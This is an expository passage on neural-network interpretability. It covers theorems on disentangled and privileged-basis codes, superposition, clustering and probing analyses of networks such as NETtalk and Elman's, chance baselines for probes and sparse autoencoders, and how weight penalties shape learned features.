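The rotation argument works only if no other operation comes between W₁ and W₂. Most networks apply a nonlinear function there, to each unit separately. A common one is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

Applying it to the table above turns the canary into (0.66, 0.71) and the salmon into (0.66, 0) in the unrotated network, so both animals still activate the kingdom unit. In the rotated network they become (0.97, 0) and (0, 0.97), so they share no active unit. The plants are (0, 0) in both networks. No rotation turns one of these codes into the other, so later layers now receive different information depending on which distinctions the units represent.

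In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say a layer has a *privileged basis* when its design makes individual units special, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately. They argue that without a privileged basis, there is no reason to expect individual units to be interpretable, and an observer should look for directions in the layer's activations instead. A privileged basis does not guarantee that features will line up with units, because that also depends on what else training rewards.

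### One factor per unit at the lowest cost

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove that requiring a network's activity to be non-negative and as low as possible can be enough to align its features with individual units. Both conditions come from biology, since a nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy.

The theorem concerns *factors*, quantities that vary in the data, such as an object's size and brightness. A code is *disentangled*, in Whittington and colleagues' sense, if no unit responds to more than one factor. Suppose that two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, both range evenly from −1 to 1, and compare two possible units:

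- A mixed unit computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Its lowest value is −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay nonnegative.
- A pure unit computes e₁. Its lowest value is −1, so it needs a bias of only 1.

The mixed unit and the pure unit both have a variance of ⅓. The penalty on a unit is its average squared activity, which equals its variance plus the square of its bias. This comes to 0.33 + 1.96 = 2.29 for the mixed unit and 0.33 + 1 = 1.33 for the pure one. The mixed unit's penalty is higher because its bias must be large enough to offset both factors pushing it down at once.

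The full proof repeats this comparison for any number of units. Let M be the table of weights from factors to units, and let every factor have mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The total cost is then

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² × (the sum, over all units, of |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ| for every pair of different factors k and l),

where C is the total variance of the hidden activities. The theorem holds C constant, since otherwise the cheapest code would be no activity at all. Only the last term can change, and it reaches zero only when each unit carries at most one factor. Several units may still share a factor, and some factors may have no unit.

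Theorem 2 of the same paper covers a more realistic case, in which the network receives only linear mixtures of the factors. It must reproduce these mixtures exactly through outgoing weights with a fixed sum of squares. If the factors affect the data equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the optimal nonnegative code again has one factor per unit, and now it must represent every factor.

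Jacob Zavatone-Veth pointed out that the published version of Theorem 2 was wrong because it lacked two assumptions. It did not require the hidden activities to be a linear function of the factors. It also required the outgoing weights only to be finite. No code was then optimal, because the network could always shrink its activities further and enlarge the weights to compensate. Whittington and colleagues have added both assumptions.

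Their counterexample shows why linearity matters. It uses two factors, e₁ and e₂, that range evenly from −1 to 1, with u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four units carry the positive part of u, the negative part of u, the positive part of v and the negative part of v. Subtracting the paired units gives back u and v, so a linear read-out can recover both factors. Although every unit depends on both factors, the units' mean squared activities sum to ⅔, half the total for the best linear code. No nonnegative code with outgoing weights of the same size has a lower total.

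The same construction with e₁ and e₂ in place of u and v also has a cost of exactly ⅔, so the rotated codes are tied again. A layer of ReLUs can compute either code, so for such layers nonnegative activity and low cost do not by themselves guarantee one factor per unit. Whittington and colleagues did find one factor per unit in nonlinear networks trained with penalties on activity and weights, but this evidence is experimental.

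The theorem also describes only the optimal code, and training may produce a different one. Saxe and colleagues' theory describes training itself, but only for linear networks.

Hinton's family-tree network meets some of the assumptions of Theorem 2:

| Assumption | The family-tree network |
|---|---|
| Activity is never negative | Yes. Logistic units range from 0 to 1. |
| Training keeps activity low | No. Weight decay pulls a logistic unit towards 0.5, not 0. |
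| Outgoing weights have a fixed total size | Only loosely, through weight decay. |
| Hidden activity is linear in the factors | No. It follows the logistic curve, which is roughly linear only in the middle. |
| A linear read-out reproduces the data | No. The person units feed another layer of logistic units. |
| Factors are independent | Nationality is independent of the others. Generation and branch are not independent of each other. |
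| Factors have symmetrical ranges | Nationality does. Generation does not, with four people in each family's oldest generation, six in the middle and two in the youngest. |

The theorem makes a unit like Hinton's nationality unit less surprising, because nationality best fits the assumptions about factors and the network's activities cannot be negative. However, the theorem does not explain the unit.

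Another result in the paper is closer to Hinton's one-hot inputs, but supports the opposite prediction. When a network must represent one of several equally likely categories whose answers share nothing, the most efficient nonnegative code gives each unit at most one category. With enough hidden units, the same pressure for efficiency would favour a unit for each person over a unit for each generation. Hinton's bottleneck had too few units for that, and the answers for different people had a great deal in common.

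### When factors go together

Factors in real data are rarely independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which a linear network with low, nonnegative activity should still represent them in separate neurons. This depends mostly on whether the factors' extreme values occur together.

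The reason lies in the bias. A mixed unit is expensive because both factors may push it to its lowest point at once. If that combination never occurs, the unit can manage with a smaller bias. For uncorrelated factors, mixing is cheaper whenever

(bias of the mixed unit)² < (bias of one pure unit)² + (bias of the other)².

Data with two factors can be plotted as points in a plane, with one factor along each axis. If the points reach all four corners of the surrounding rectangle, the most efficient code has one factor per unit, even when the factors are strongly correlated. If a large enough corner is missing, the most efficient code mixes the factors. For any data set, the most efficient code has one factor per unit exactly when the outline of the points encloses an ellipse that depends on the factors' lowest values and correlations. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a data set in which removing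 a single point changed the most efficient code from one factor per unit to a mixed code.

Some combinations of generation and branch never occur in the family trees. Generation can be scored as 1 for the oldest, 0 for the middle and −1 for the youngest, and branch as 1 for left, −1 for right and 0 for the two youngest people in each family. These two scores are uncorrelated, and the average generation score is ⅙. Measured from the average, a pure generation unit needs a bias of 5/6 (if it is more active for younger people) and a pure branch unit needs a bias of 1. The squares of these biases add up to 1.69. A unit that adds generation and branch needs a bias of only 7/6, whose square is 1.36, because the people with the lowest generation score never have the lowest branch score. The most efficient linear code would therefore mix generation and branch at least partly. The condition also fails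 if the youngest are counted as members of the left branch.

Hinton's diagram nevertheless has one unit for generation and another for branch. Saving energy cannot explain this separation, which is unsurprising because the network had no penalty on activity. The explanation must instead come from the questions or from the layers that use the person units, and neither theory covers those.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea outside its linear setting. For example, they trained ReLU networks, with penalties on activity and weights, to identify which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing corner combinations of these two factors from the training data caused the hidden units to mix them, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place had less effect.

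In another simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit responded to only one object. When the researchers analysed the units as if only two of the objects existed, the units for the third object appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two. An observer with an incomplete list of features can therefore mistake a perfectly selective unit for a mixed one.

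*Convex Efficient Coding* extends this work to factors that overlap in their effects on the data. A penalty on weights pushes the codes for overlapping factors together. This can mix factors that would otherwise stay separate, but it can also separate some that would otherwise mix. Dorrell and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for the optimal code to recover the factors.

They also address the rotation problem. If the units in a nonnegative code respond differently enough from each other, any rotation that does more than reorder them makes some activity negative. Every network with the best possible code must then contain the same units, perhaps in a different order. This is the strongest theoretical support so far for expecting units to recur. But the general theory assumes that training finds the best code. It also requires more hidden units than data points, unless the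 best code uses few units, whereas Hinton's bottleneck has fewer units than data points.

### Why inputs alone are not enough

All these results need assumptions about the network and its data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that some such assumptions are unavoidable when a method learns from inputs without answers.

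Suppose that pictures vary in size and brightness, and that these two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors, roughly "large and bright" and "large but dim", which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The new pair could have produced exactly the same collection of pictures, so a method that uses only the pictures has no way to determine which pair to recover. Units that match one pair will each mix the two factors of the other.

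Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent, continuous factors. Infinitely many transformations make each new factor depend on all the old ones but leave the overall distribution unchanged. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that even infinite data cannot distinguish between these alternatives.

This is compatible with Whittington and colleagues' theorem. Rotating two evenly distributed factors turns a square of points into a diamond, which a method can detect. Only a nonlinear transformation can hide the change, and Whittington and colleagues allow only linear codes. Their restriction is an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues stress that learning disentangled factors may well be possible in practice if the method's biases suit the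 data.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (Locatello et al., 2019) reports training more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images. It compared six methods designed to disentangle the factors that vary between images, such as shape and colour, by representing each one separately. The random seed and the strength of the penalty used in training seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The study found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled networks without labels for the true factors.

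The theorem does not apply directly to the family-tree network, because that network learns from answers and its features, such as nationality, are not continuous. Learning from answers can rule out many alternatives, but the rotated canary network shows that it does not always determine which unit carries which distinction.

### More features than units

In the cases so far, each feature could in principle have had its own direction. Elhage and colleagues examine what happens when there are too many features for that. They call it *superposition* when a code represents more features than it has dimensions, and they call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things.

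Their simplest example is a small network that squeezes five features of differing importance into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them through ReLUs. What it learns depends on how *sparse* the features are, that is, how often each one is absent:

- When all the features are usually present, the two most important ones get directions at right angles. The network drops the other three.
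- When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represents four features as two opposite pairs. It drops the least important one.
- At 90 per cent, it represents all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

An opposite pair works because, when one feature is active, the read-out for the other is negative and the ReLU turns it into 0. Errors arise only when both are active, which happens for 4 per cent of inputs if each is independently present a fifth of the time. In a regular pentagon, an active feature also produces a false signal of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. This interference causes errors unless the network filters it out. As features become rarer, such collisions cause less error than leaving a feature out.

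A layer of n units can have only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. When features outnumber units, they cannot each have their own, so some units must be polysemantic, however strongly training favours units that respond to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

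Whether Hinton's network uses superposition depends on what we count as its features. If each person is a feature, the six person units hold 24 features, each absent from most questions. If the features are instead nationality, generation and branch, there are only three, and they apply to nearly everybody. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. A fairly clean nationality unit fits that pattern, because every question in the family-tree task is about either an English or an Italian person.

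*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews several studies that build on the toy models. One concludes that the best use of limited capacity is to let less important features share units. Another finds that units can become polysemantic by accident, through noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity, even when there is no shortage of dimensions. A unit that responds to unrelated things therefore does not prove that the network had too few units to keep them apart.

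## Looking for concepts in patterns of activity

Single weights are hard to interpret beyond the first layer of a network with one-hot inputs. Researchers therefore record the activity of a whole layer for each input and look for concepts in the patterns.

### Clusters, components and probes

*Hierarchical clustering* sorts the patterns into a tree. The researcher measures the distance between each pair of patterns and joins the closest two into a group, then treats that group as a single item and repeats the process until all the patterns are in one tree.

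The two-unit network from the previous section has activities (0.66, 0.71) for the canary, (0.66, −0.71) for the salmon and (−0.66, 0) for both the oak and the rose. The two plants are 0 apart, so they join first. The canary and the salmon are 1.42 apart and join next. An animal and a plant are 1.50 apart, so the two pairs join last, which puts animals on one branch and plants on the other. Rotating the units changes none of these distances, so the rotated network gives the same tree.

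Clustering produces a tree from any set of patterns, even random ones, so a tree alone is not evidence that the network has learned a concept. Trees also represent nested distinctions better than ones that cut across each other. For example, if people differ in both nationality and generation, the tree must split them by one first, and the other then appears as separate, smaller splits within each branch.

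*Principal components* are directions rather than groups. The researcher subtracts the average pattern, finds the direction along which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. In the example, the first component separates animals from plants and accounts for 63% of the variance. The second separates the canary from the salmon and accounts for the other 37%. The rotated network again gives the same answer. But if two distinctions have equal variance, the choice of components is arbitrary, and if their directions are not at right angles, the components will mix them.

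With both methods, the observer adds the labels afterwards, whereas a researcher using a probe chooses a label first, such as "animal". The researcher then trains the probe to predict that label from the network's activities, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The probe is usually *linear*, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activities, adds a constant and predicts "yes" if the result is above zero. Its accuracy measures how well the best direction it finds separates examples with the label from those without it.

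### NETtalk: vowels apart from consonants

The first well-known use of clustering on a trained network was on NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. NETtalk takes seven letters of text at a time and is trained to produce the speech sound, or phoneme, for the middle one. It has 29 input units for each of the seven positions (203 in all), 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The version they analysed got 95% of phonemes right on the 1,000 most common English words.

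About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few units were easy to label, including one that responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore averaged the hidden activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and clustered the averages into a tree. Its top split separated vowels from consonants completely. They repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks that did the same job, but the trees agreed in all but details.

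The correct answers used to train NETtalk already distinguished vowels from ordinary consonants. Its 26 output units stood for features of pronunciation, such as "nasal" or "voiced". The code for every vowel, unlike the code for an ordinary consonant, included a tongue height (high, medium or low).

In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) removed this hint by giving each phoneme its own output unit. He averaged the hidden activity for each of 48 phonemes over 1,000 new words, and the averages still fell into a vowel branch and a consonant branch, with two exceptions. This result is much better evidence that the grouping arose in training.

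The finer groupings were less consistent between the two analyses. In the original, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by sound. In Rosenberg's, the vowels grouped by where in the mouth the speaker makes them, and the consonants grouped by letter, with five that English often spells with a "t" falling together. The two studies used different output codes and averaged over different things, and either difference could explain the reversal.

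Rosenberg also ran a factor analysis on ten vowels, rotating the leading components to make them easier to interpret. He could predict each vowel's place in the mouth and its tongue height from three factors, with a correlation of 0.96 in both cases. This is a strong result, but less impressive than it sounds, because three unrelated predictors fitted to ten vowels would reach a correlation of nearly 0.6 on average.

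He then looked for the same pattern in the dictionary, without a network. He counted how often English spells each vowel sound with each letter and ran the same analysis on that table. The spelling table predicted place in the mouth almost as well as the hidden units had, with a correlation of 0.95. It predicted tongue height less well, at 0.79, which could easily be chance with four factors and ten vowels. So the front-to-back map of the vowels was already in English spelling, and the network only had to preserve it. For tongue height, the network may have had to combine several letters.

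### Elman's network: nouns, verbs and animals

Jeffrey Elman's network had a harder task, because nothing in its inputs or outputs described the words. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained it to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words had a one-hot code. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units, plus 150 *context units* that gave it a memory of earlier words by holding a copy of the hidden activity from the previous word.

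A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from about 15 templates, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food. The network went through the resulting stream of about 27,500 words six times. The next word could not be predicted with certainty, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the true probabilities of each possible next word. They matched closely, with an average cosine of 0.916, where 1 would be a perfect match.

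Elman then averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree split into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they needed an object, could take one or never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included a group of breakable things and a group of foods.

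Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averaging could create such clusters without any learning. In these sentences a verb always follows a noun, so whenever the network receives a verb, the context units hold a pattern left by a noun. Over thousands of occurrences, the context's average contribution is similar for all the verbs. Even random weights would pass this similarity on to the hidden units.

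Elman responded by clustering all the individual patterns, one for each occurrence of each word. He reports that the tree was the same, except that each word's branch divided into its separate occurrences, and that no occurrence landed in another word's branch. This rules out averaging as the source of the tree. It does not fully show that training produced the tree, because every occurrence of a word shares an input unit and every verb still follows a noun. Clustering the same network's activity before training would test this directly.

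In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout the input to the trained network, without training it further. "Zog" took the same position in the tree that "man" had occupied. The weights from the "zog" input unit were still random, because back-propagation doesn't change the weights from an input unit that is always off. The word's position must therefore have come from the words before it, which the network had learned to use.

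Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the study and got a worse tree, with nouns and verbs poorly separated. Their network also predicted less accurately, with an error of 0.2 against Elman's 0.05. They suggest that their one-hot codes could explain the difference, but Elman's paper describes one-hot codes too. When they averaged the hidden patterns by the next word instead of the word just seen, the categories separated much better. This makes sense because the hidden units need to carry information about the word the network is trained to predict.

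Like Rosenberg, they also tried the analysis without the network. They clustered the words by the probabilities of the words that followed them, measured directly from the sentences, and got a tree very similar to the network's. Neither result shows that the networks' categories are unreal, but such a tree describes the sentences at least as much as it describes the network.

Clustering also discards the order of events. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991), the network processed sentences with relative clauses and had to keep track of, for example, whether a distant subject was singular or plural. Elman analysed the activity of the 70-unit main hidden layer with principal components, which can show how the network's state changes from word to word. He concluded that the hidden patterns encoded grammatical relations and the nesting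 of clauses.

### How often a probe succeeds by chance

With enough units, a linear probe can fit almost any label, because it can use any direction through the layer's activity. So although the researcher names the concept first and gets a score, probes are not necessarily more rigorous than trees.

A theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965 makes it possible to calculate how easily this happens. Suppose that N items each have a pattern of activity over d units. There are 2ᴺ ways to label every item "yes" or "no". The number of these labellings that a linear probe can reproduce perfectly is

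2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the 24 people in Hinton's family trees there are 16,777,216 possible labellings. With six units, the sum in brackets is 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855 + 33,649 + 100,947 = 145,499, so a probe can reproduce 290,998 of them.

| Units available to the probe | Share of all labellings of 24 people that it can reproduce |
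|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% |
| 6 | 1.7% |
| 11 | 50% |
| 12 | 66% |
| 23 or more | 100% |

A perfect probe for nationality on Hinton's six person units would thus be fairly good evidence that the units distinguish nationality not just by chance. With 12 units it would be almost no evidence, because a probe could perfectly fit two out of three random labellings. Modern language models have thousands of units in a layer, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can fit any labels.

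The single nationality unit in Hinton's diagram is far stronger evidence. A unit that orders the 24 people at random has a 2 in C(24, 12) chance, or 2 in 2,704,156, of separating the 12 English people from the 12 Italians. With six units, the chance that at least one does so is about 4 in a million. The probe's 1.7% is thousands of times larger because the probe can use any weighted combination of the six units, not just each unit alone.

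Cover's formula requires the patterns to be in *general position*. For two units, this means that no three people lie on one line, and for six units, that no seven lie in one five-dimensional slice. Random weights practically always satisfy this, but trained ones may not. For example, if Colin and Charlotte had the same code in Hinton's network, no probe could tell them apart. Such coincidences can only reduce the number of labellings that a probe can reproduce, so the table gives upper limits. The percentages are averages over all labellings, and even splits, such as 12 against 12, are usually harder to reproduce than lopsided ones. The figure for a single unit assumes that every order of the 24 people is equally likely.

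Small groups are much easier to match by chance. If a label applies to only two people, such as the two youngest English ones, the chance that at least one of six units that order people at random puts both at the same end is about 4%, compared with 4 in a million for a label that splits the people evenly.

Trying many labels makes a chance success more likely. With six units, the chance that a probe perfectly reproduces at least one unrelated label is about 50% after 40 labels and 83% after 100. With 12 units, it is 96% after only three labels. But trying many labels hardly weakens the single-unit result. After 40 unrelated even splits, the chance that some unit matches one of them is still only about 1 in 5,600.

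### Random labels, fixed labels and untrained networks

The simplest remedy is to choose the label before looking at the activity, so that the 1.7% applies without correction. If the researcher tries several labels, reporting all of them lets the reader correct the figure.

Testing the probe on items it was not trained on also helps. If the labels are random, the probe will be right only half the time for a new person, however well it fitted the others. But this works only if the test items are really new, and in language the same words keep coming back. A probe for parts of speech can learn from the training sentences that "dog" is a noun and get "dog" right in every test sentence, even if the network's activity shows only which word it was given.

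John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in their 2019 paper *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For each probing task they built a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model released in 2018. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer of its own scored 97.3% on parts of speech, but 92.8% on the random tags. Judged by the first score alone, the two probes are equally good. The control shows that the larger one could have got most of its success by memorising words. (Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity", which is not the sense of the word used here.)

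Another control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. The family-tree network doesn't need this experiment. Its one-hot inputs and random starting weights give the 24 people random patterns, so the table above already shows what share of labellings a probe could reproduce before training. Researchers do have to measure the baseline when a network's inputs resemble each other, because random weights preserve much of that resemblance. For example, an untrained network that receives photographs will tend to give similar pictures similar patterns. Testing with random labels would not reveal this problem, because the similarity is real even though it doesn't come from learning.

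### Readable features in untrained language models

Untrained baselines have caused the most problems for methods that search for features automatically. The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to copy the activity of one layer of a language model. Its hidden layer is much wider than the layer it copies, but only a few of its hidden units may be active at once. Researchers hope that each hidden unit will then represent one feature of the model, even where the model's own units each respond to many things. Because there can be tens of thousands of these hidden units, another language model writes a short explanation of each from the passages that activate it most. A further test scores each explanation by how well it predicts where the unit is active.

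In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of *transformers* (the kind of network behind today's language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One had the model's starting weights, and others had new random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

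The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results. In another control, Heap and colleagues used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a word a new random code, so the word had no consistent identity. The scores then fell almost to chance.

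This control suggests that readable features can come from the input words themselves. A random transformer still receives the same code each time the word "trainers" appears and passes some trace of it to later layers. An autoencoder can find that trace, and the resulting feature is easy to explain. One feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-weight model had "trainers" as the active word in all its top examples. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In random models, features tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features that covered many words still had accurate explanations, such as one that responded to phrases about economic development.

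The results therefore do not rule out that trained models have learned a great deal. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores fail to show it. They also mention earlier studies, on one-layer language models and on chess, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything rare and simple in the input, whereas concepts in language often do.

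Later work supports the warning about scores but also shows that it depends on the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high explanation scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search of a model's own units, without an autoencoder. On untrained versions of three models, its unsupervised search found no features in two and one in the third, which grouped the unrelated words "widely", "itched" and "installed".

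Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, so training could still change the directions quite a lot. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came equally close on tests of probing and editing. A test on artificial data is stronger evidence against these autoencoders. The researchers built patterns from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best found 43%.

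A feature counts as learned only if people can recognise it and it is missing, or much weaker, in the same network before training.

### Strong features and weak ones

The methods can find concepts that the network did not learn, and they can also miss concepts that it learned and relies on.

In their 2024 paper *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to compute several known features of each input at once, with a separate output for each feature. Some features were simple, such as one that a weighted sum of the inputs can compute. Others were complex, such as whether an odd or even number of certain inputs is on. The networks learned to compute all of them equally well, but the simple features accounted for much more of the variance in the hidden activity than the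 complex ones. Features that the networks learned earlier also tended to account for more of it.

For example, suppose that a layer represents feature A by an activity of +2 or −2 along one direction and feature B by +0.5 or −0.5 along another. The network multiplies the activity for A by 0.5 and the activity for B by 2, so both outputs are exactly +1 or −1 and equally accurate. If each feature is present half the time, A accounts for 94% of the variance and B for 6%. The first principal component is A, and a clustering tree makes its first split by A. Someone who kept only the first component would conclude that the network hardly represents B. A linear probe would find both features if there were little noise.

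The split at the top of the NETtalk tree, between vowels and consonants, is also one of the first distinctions the network learned. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that early in training the network could tell vowels from consonants but still produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. The split may be prominent partly because the network learned it early, as Saxe and colleagues' theory of strong distinctions would lead us to expect, and not because the final answers depend heavily on it.

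*Representation Biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, shows that the same bias distorts other common analyses. One of them compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. This mostly picks up the simple features, so two systems that share an easy computation can look alike even if they differ on a hard one.

The paper's most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Such a system gets the right answers, but its internal states look like noise to anyone without the key. Ordinary networks do not work this way, and nothing suggests that training would produce such a code. Still, the case proves that a system can use a concept that clustering, components or a simple probe would not detect. The amount of activity devoted to a feature is therefore a poor guide to how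 much the network depends on it, and measuring that dependence requires changing the activity.

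## Training penalties that make features easier to read

The evidence so far comes from networks that researchers took as they found them. A researcher can also change the training so that the finished network is easier to read. The usual way is to add a penalty to the error, so that training lowers the sum of the two:

total cost = error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Hinton used one such penalty, weight decay, to make the family-tree network's weights easier to interpret.

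### How decay sorts the weights

With weight decay, a weight that has no effect on the error only shrinks. At Hinton's rate of 0.2% per sweep, it falls to 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its starting size after 1,500 sweeps. The starting weights were no larger than 0.3, so such a weight ends at 0.015 or less. Without decay, it would keep its random starting value, and a reader of the diagram could not tell it from a small learned weight.

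A useful weight settles where decay and correction balance. Let g be the *gradient* for that weight, the rate at which the total error over the 100 questions changes as the weight grows. For all but the first 20 sweeps, Hinton used the correction

Δw(t) = −0.01g + 0.9Δw(t−1).

The last term is *momentum*, which carries over nine-tenths of the previous correction. If g stays constant, the corrections build up to −0.01g/(1 − 0.9) = −0.1g per sweep. Decay removes 0.002w per sweep, so the two cancel when 0.002|w| = 0.1|g|, or

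|w| = 50|g|.

A weight of 2 therefore needs a gradient of 0.04 to sustain it, and a weight of 0.5 needs only 0.01. This is why Rumelhart and colleagues could treat a weight's final size as a sign of its usefulness in reducing the error. More exactly, the size measures how fast the error would fall if the weight grew a little further, which doesn't directly show how much the error would rise if the weight were removed.

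By the same balance, shrinking the weights at this rate is equivalent to adding a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of their squares to the error, so a weight of 2 adds 0.04.

With Hinton's tolerant error measure, which has cut-offs at 0.8 and 0.2, the balance between weight decay and the error gradient holds only on average. A network that met this standard on every question would have no error gradient, so its weights would only shrink. Eventually an output would cross a cut-off again and create a small error, which would push the weights back up.

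Weight decay seems to have slowed training. The network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps without it, while the published weights come from 1,500 sweeps with it. But Hinton doesn't say how many sweeps the network with decay took to reach negligible error, and the published training times are doubtful anyway. A bigger gap in the evidence is that neither 1986 paper shows the weights of the network trained without decay, so we can't see how much clearer decay made them.

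### One feature, two units

Hinton noticed a side effect. Suppose that two hidden units have the same activity and feed the same unit in the next layer. One weight of size w, or two of size ½w, would deliver the same total, but

(½w)² + (½w)² = ½w².

Weight decay penalises the square of each weight, so two weights of half the size incur half the penalty of one full-size weight. Decay can therefore split a feature between two units with very similar weights, each about half as big as a single unit would need.

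The second twin also needs incoming weights, so how much the pair reduces the total penalty depends on the units' activation function. In a linear network, there may be no reduction. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half-size outgoing weights, produce the same output with the same penalty on activity and outgoing weights. Logistic units are different because they flatten out at the extremes. For example, a nationality unit with no bias that receives +4 for English people and −4 for Italians has an activity of 0.98 or 0.02, a gap of 0.96. Halving the incoming weights changes the activity to 0.88 or 0.12, so the gap only falls to 0.76. Two such twins can do the original unit's job with outgoing weights 63% as large, provided the biases in the next layer adjust a little.

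| Cost of the twins, compared with the single unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights | 50% | 80% |
| Penalty on absolute values | 100% | 127% |

A penalty on absolute values adds up |w| instead of w². Splitting a weight into two equal halves leaves this penalty unchanged, because ½|w| + ½|w| = |w|. In this example, the twins' outgoing weights add up to more than the original's, so the penalty is lower for one unit than for two.

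An observer who counts units will count a feature twice if twin units carry it, and one who removes only one twin will underrate the feature because the other still works. Hinton's diagram has only one unit devoted mainly to nationality, so weight decay did not split that feature evenly between two units.

A penalty on the absolute values of weights can also distinguish networks that a penalty on their squares treats as equal. The canary network with a kingdom unit and the rotated version without one have the same sum of squared weights, but the absolute values of all the incoming and outgoing weights add up to about 8.5 with the kingdom unit and about 9.1 in the rotated version. Training with this penalty should favour the kingdom unit over the rotated pair, although both networks give identical answers. In that case, the penalty determines which of the distinctions learned from the examples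 an observer finds in a single unit.

### Different ideas of a simple network

Every penalty contains a guess about what a good solution looks like. Weight decay amounts to a guess that all the weights should be small. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1991), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, guessed instead that there should be few of them. Their penalty for each weight is

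λ(w/w₀)² / (1 + (w/w₀)²),

where w₀ is a size that the experimenter chooses. For weights much smaller than w₀ this behaves like weight decay. For much larger ones the cost levels off at λ, so the penalty roughly counts the large weights and hardly cares how large they are.

This changes the answer for twins. With w₀ = 1, suppose that two weights from the same source must add up to 0.5. The penalty is 0.20λ if one weight carries the whole amount and 0.12λ in total if the two are equal. If they must add up to 3, the penalties are 0.90λ and 1.38λ. An even split gives the lowest penalty only while the total stays below about 1.1 times w₀. Above that, the split with the lowest penalty becomes more uneven as the total grows.

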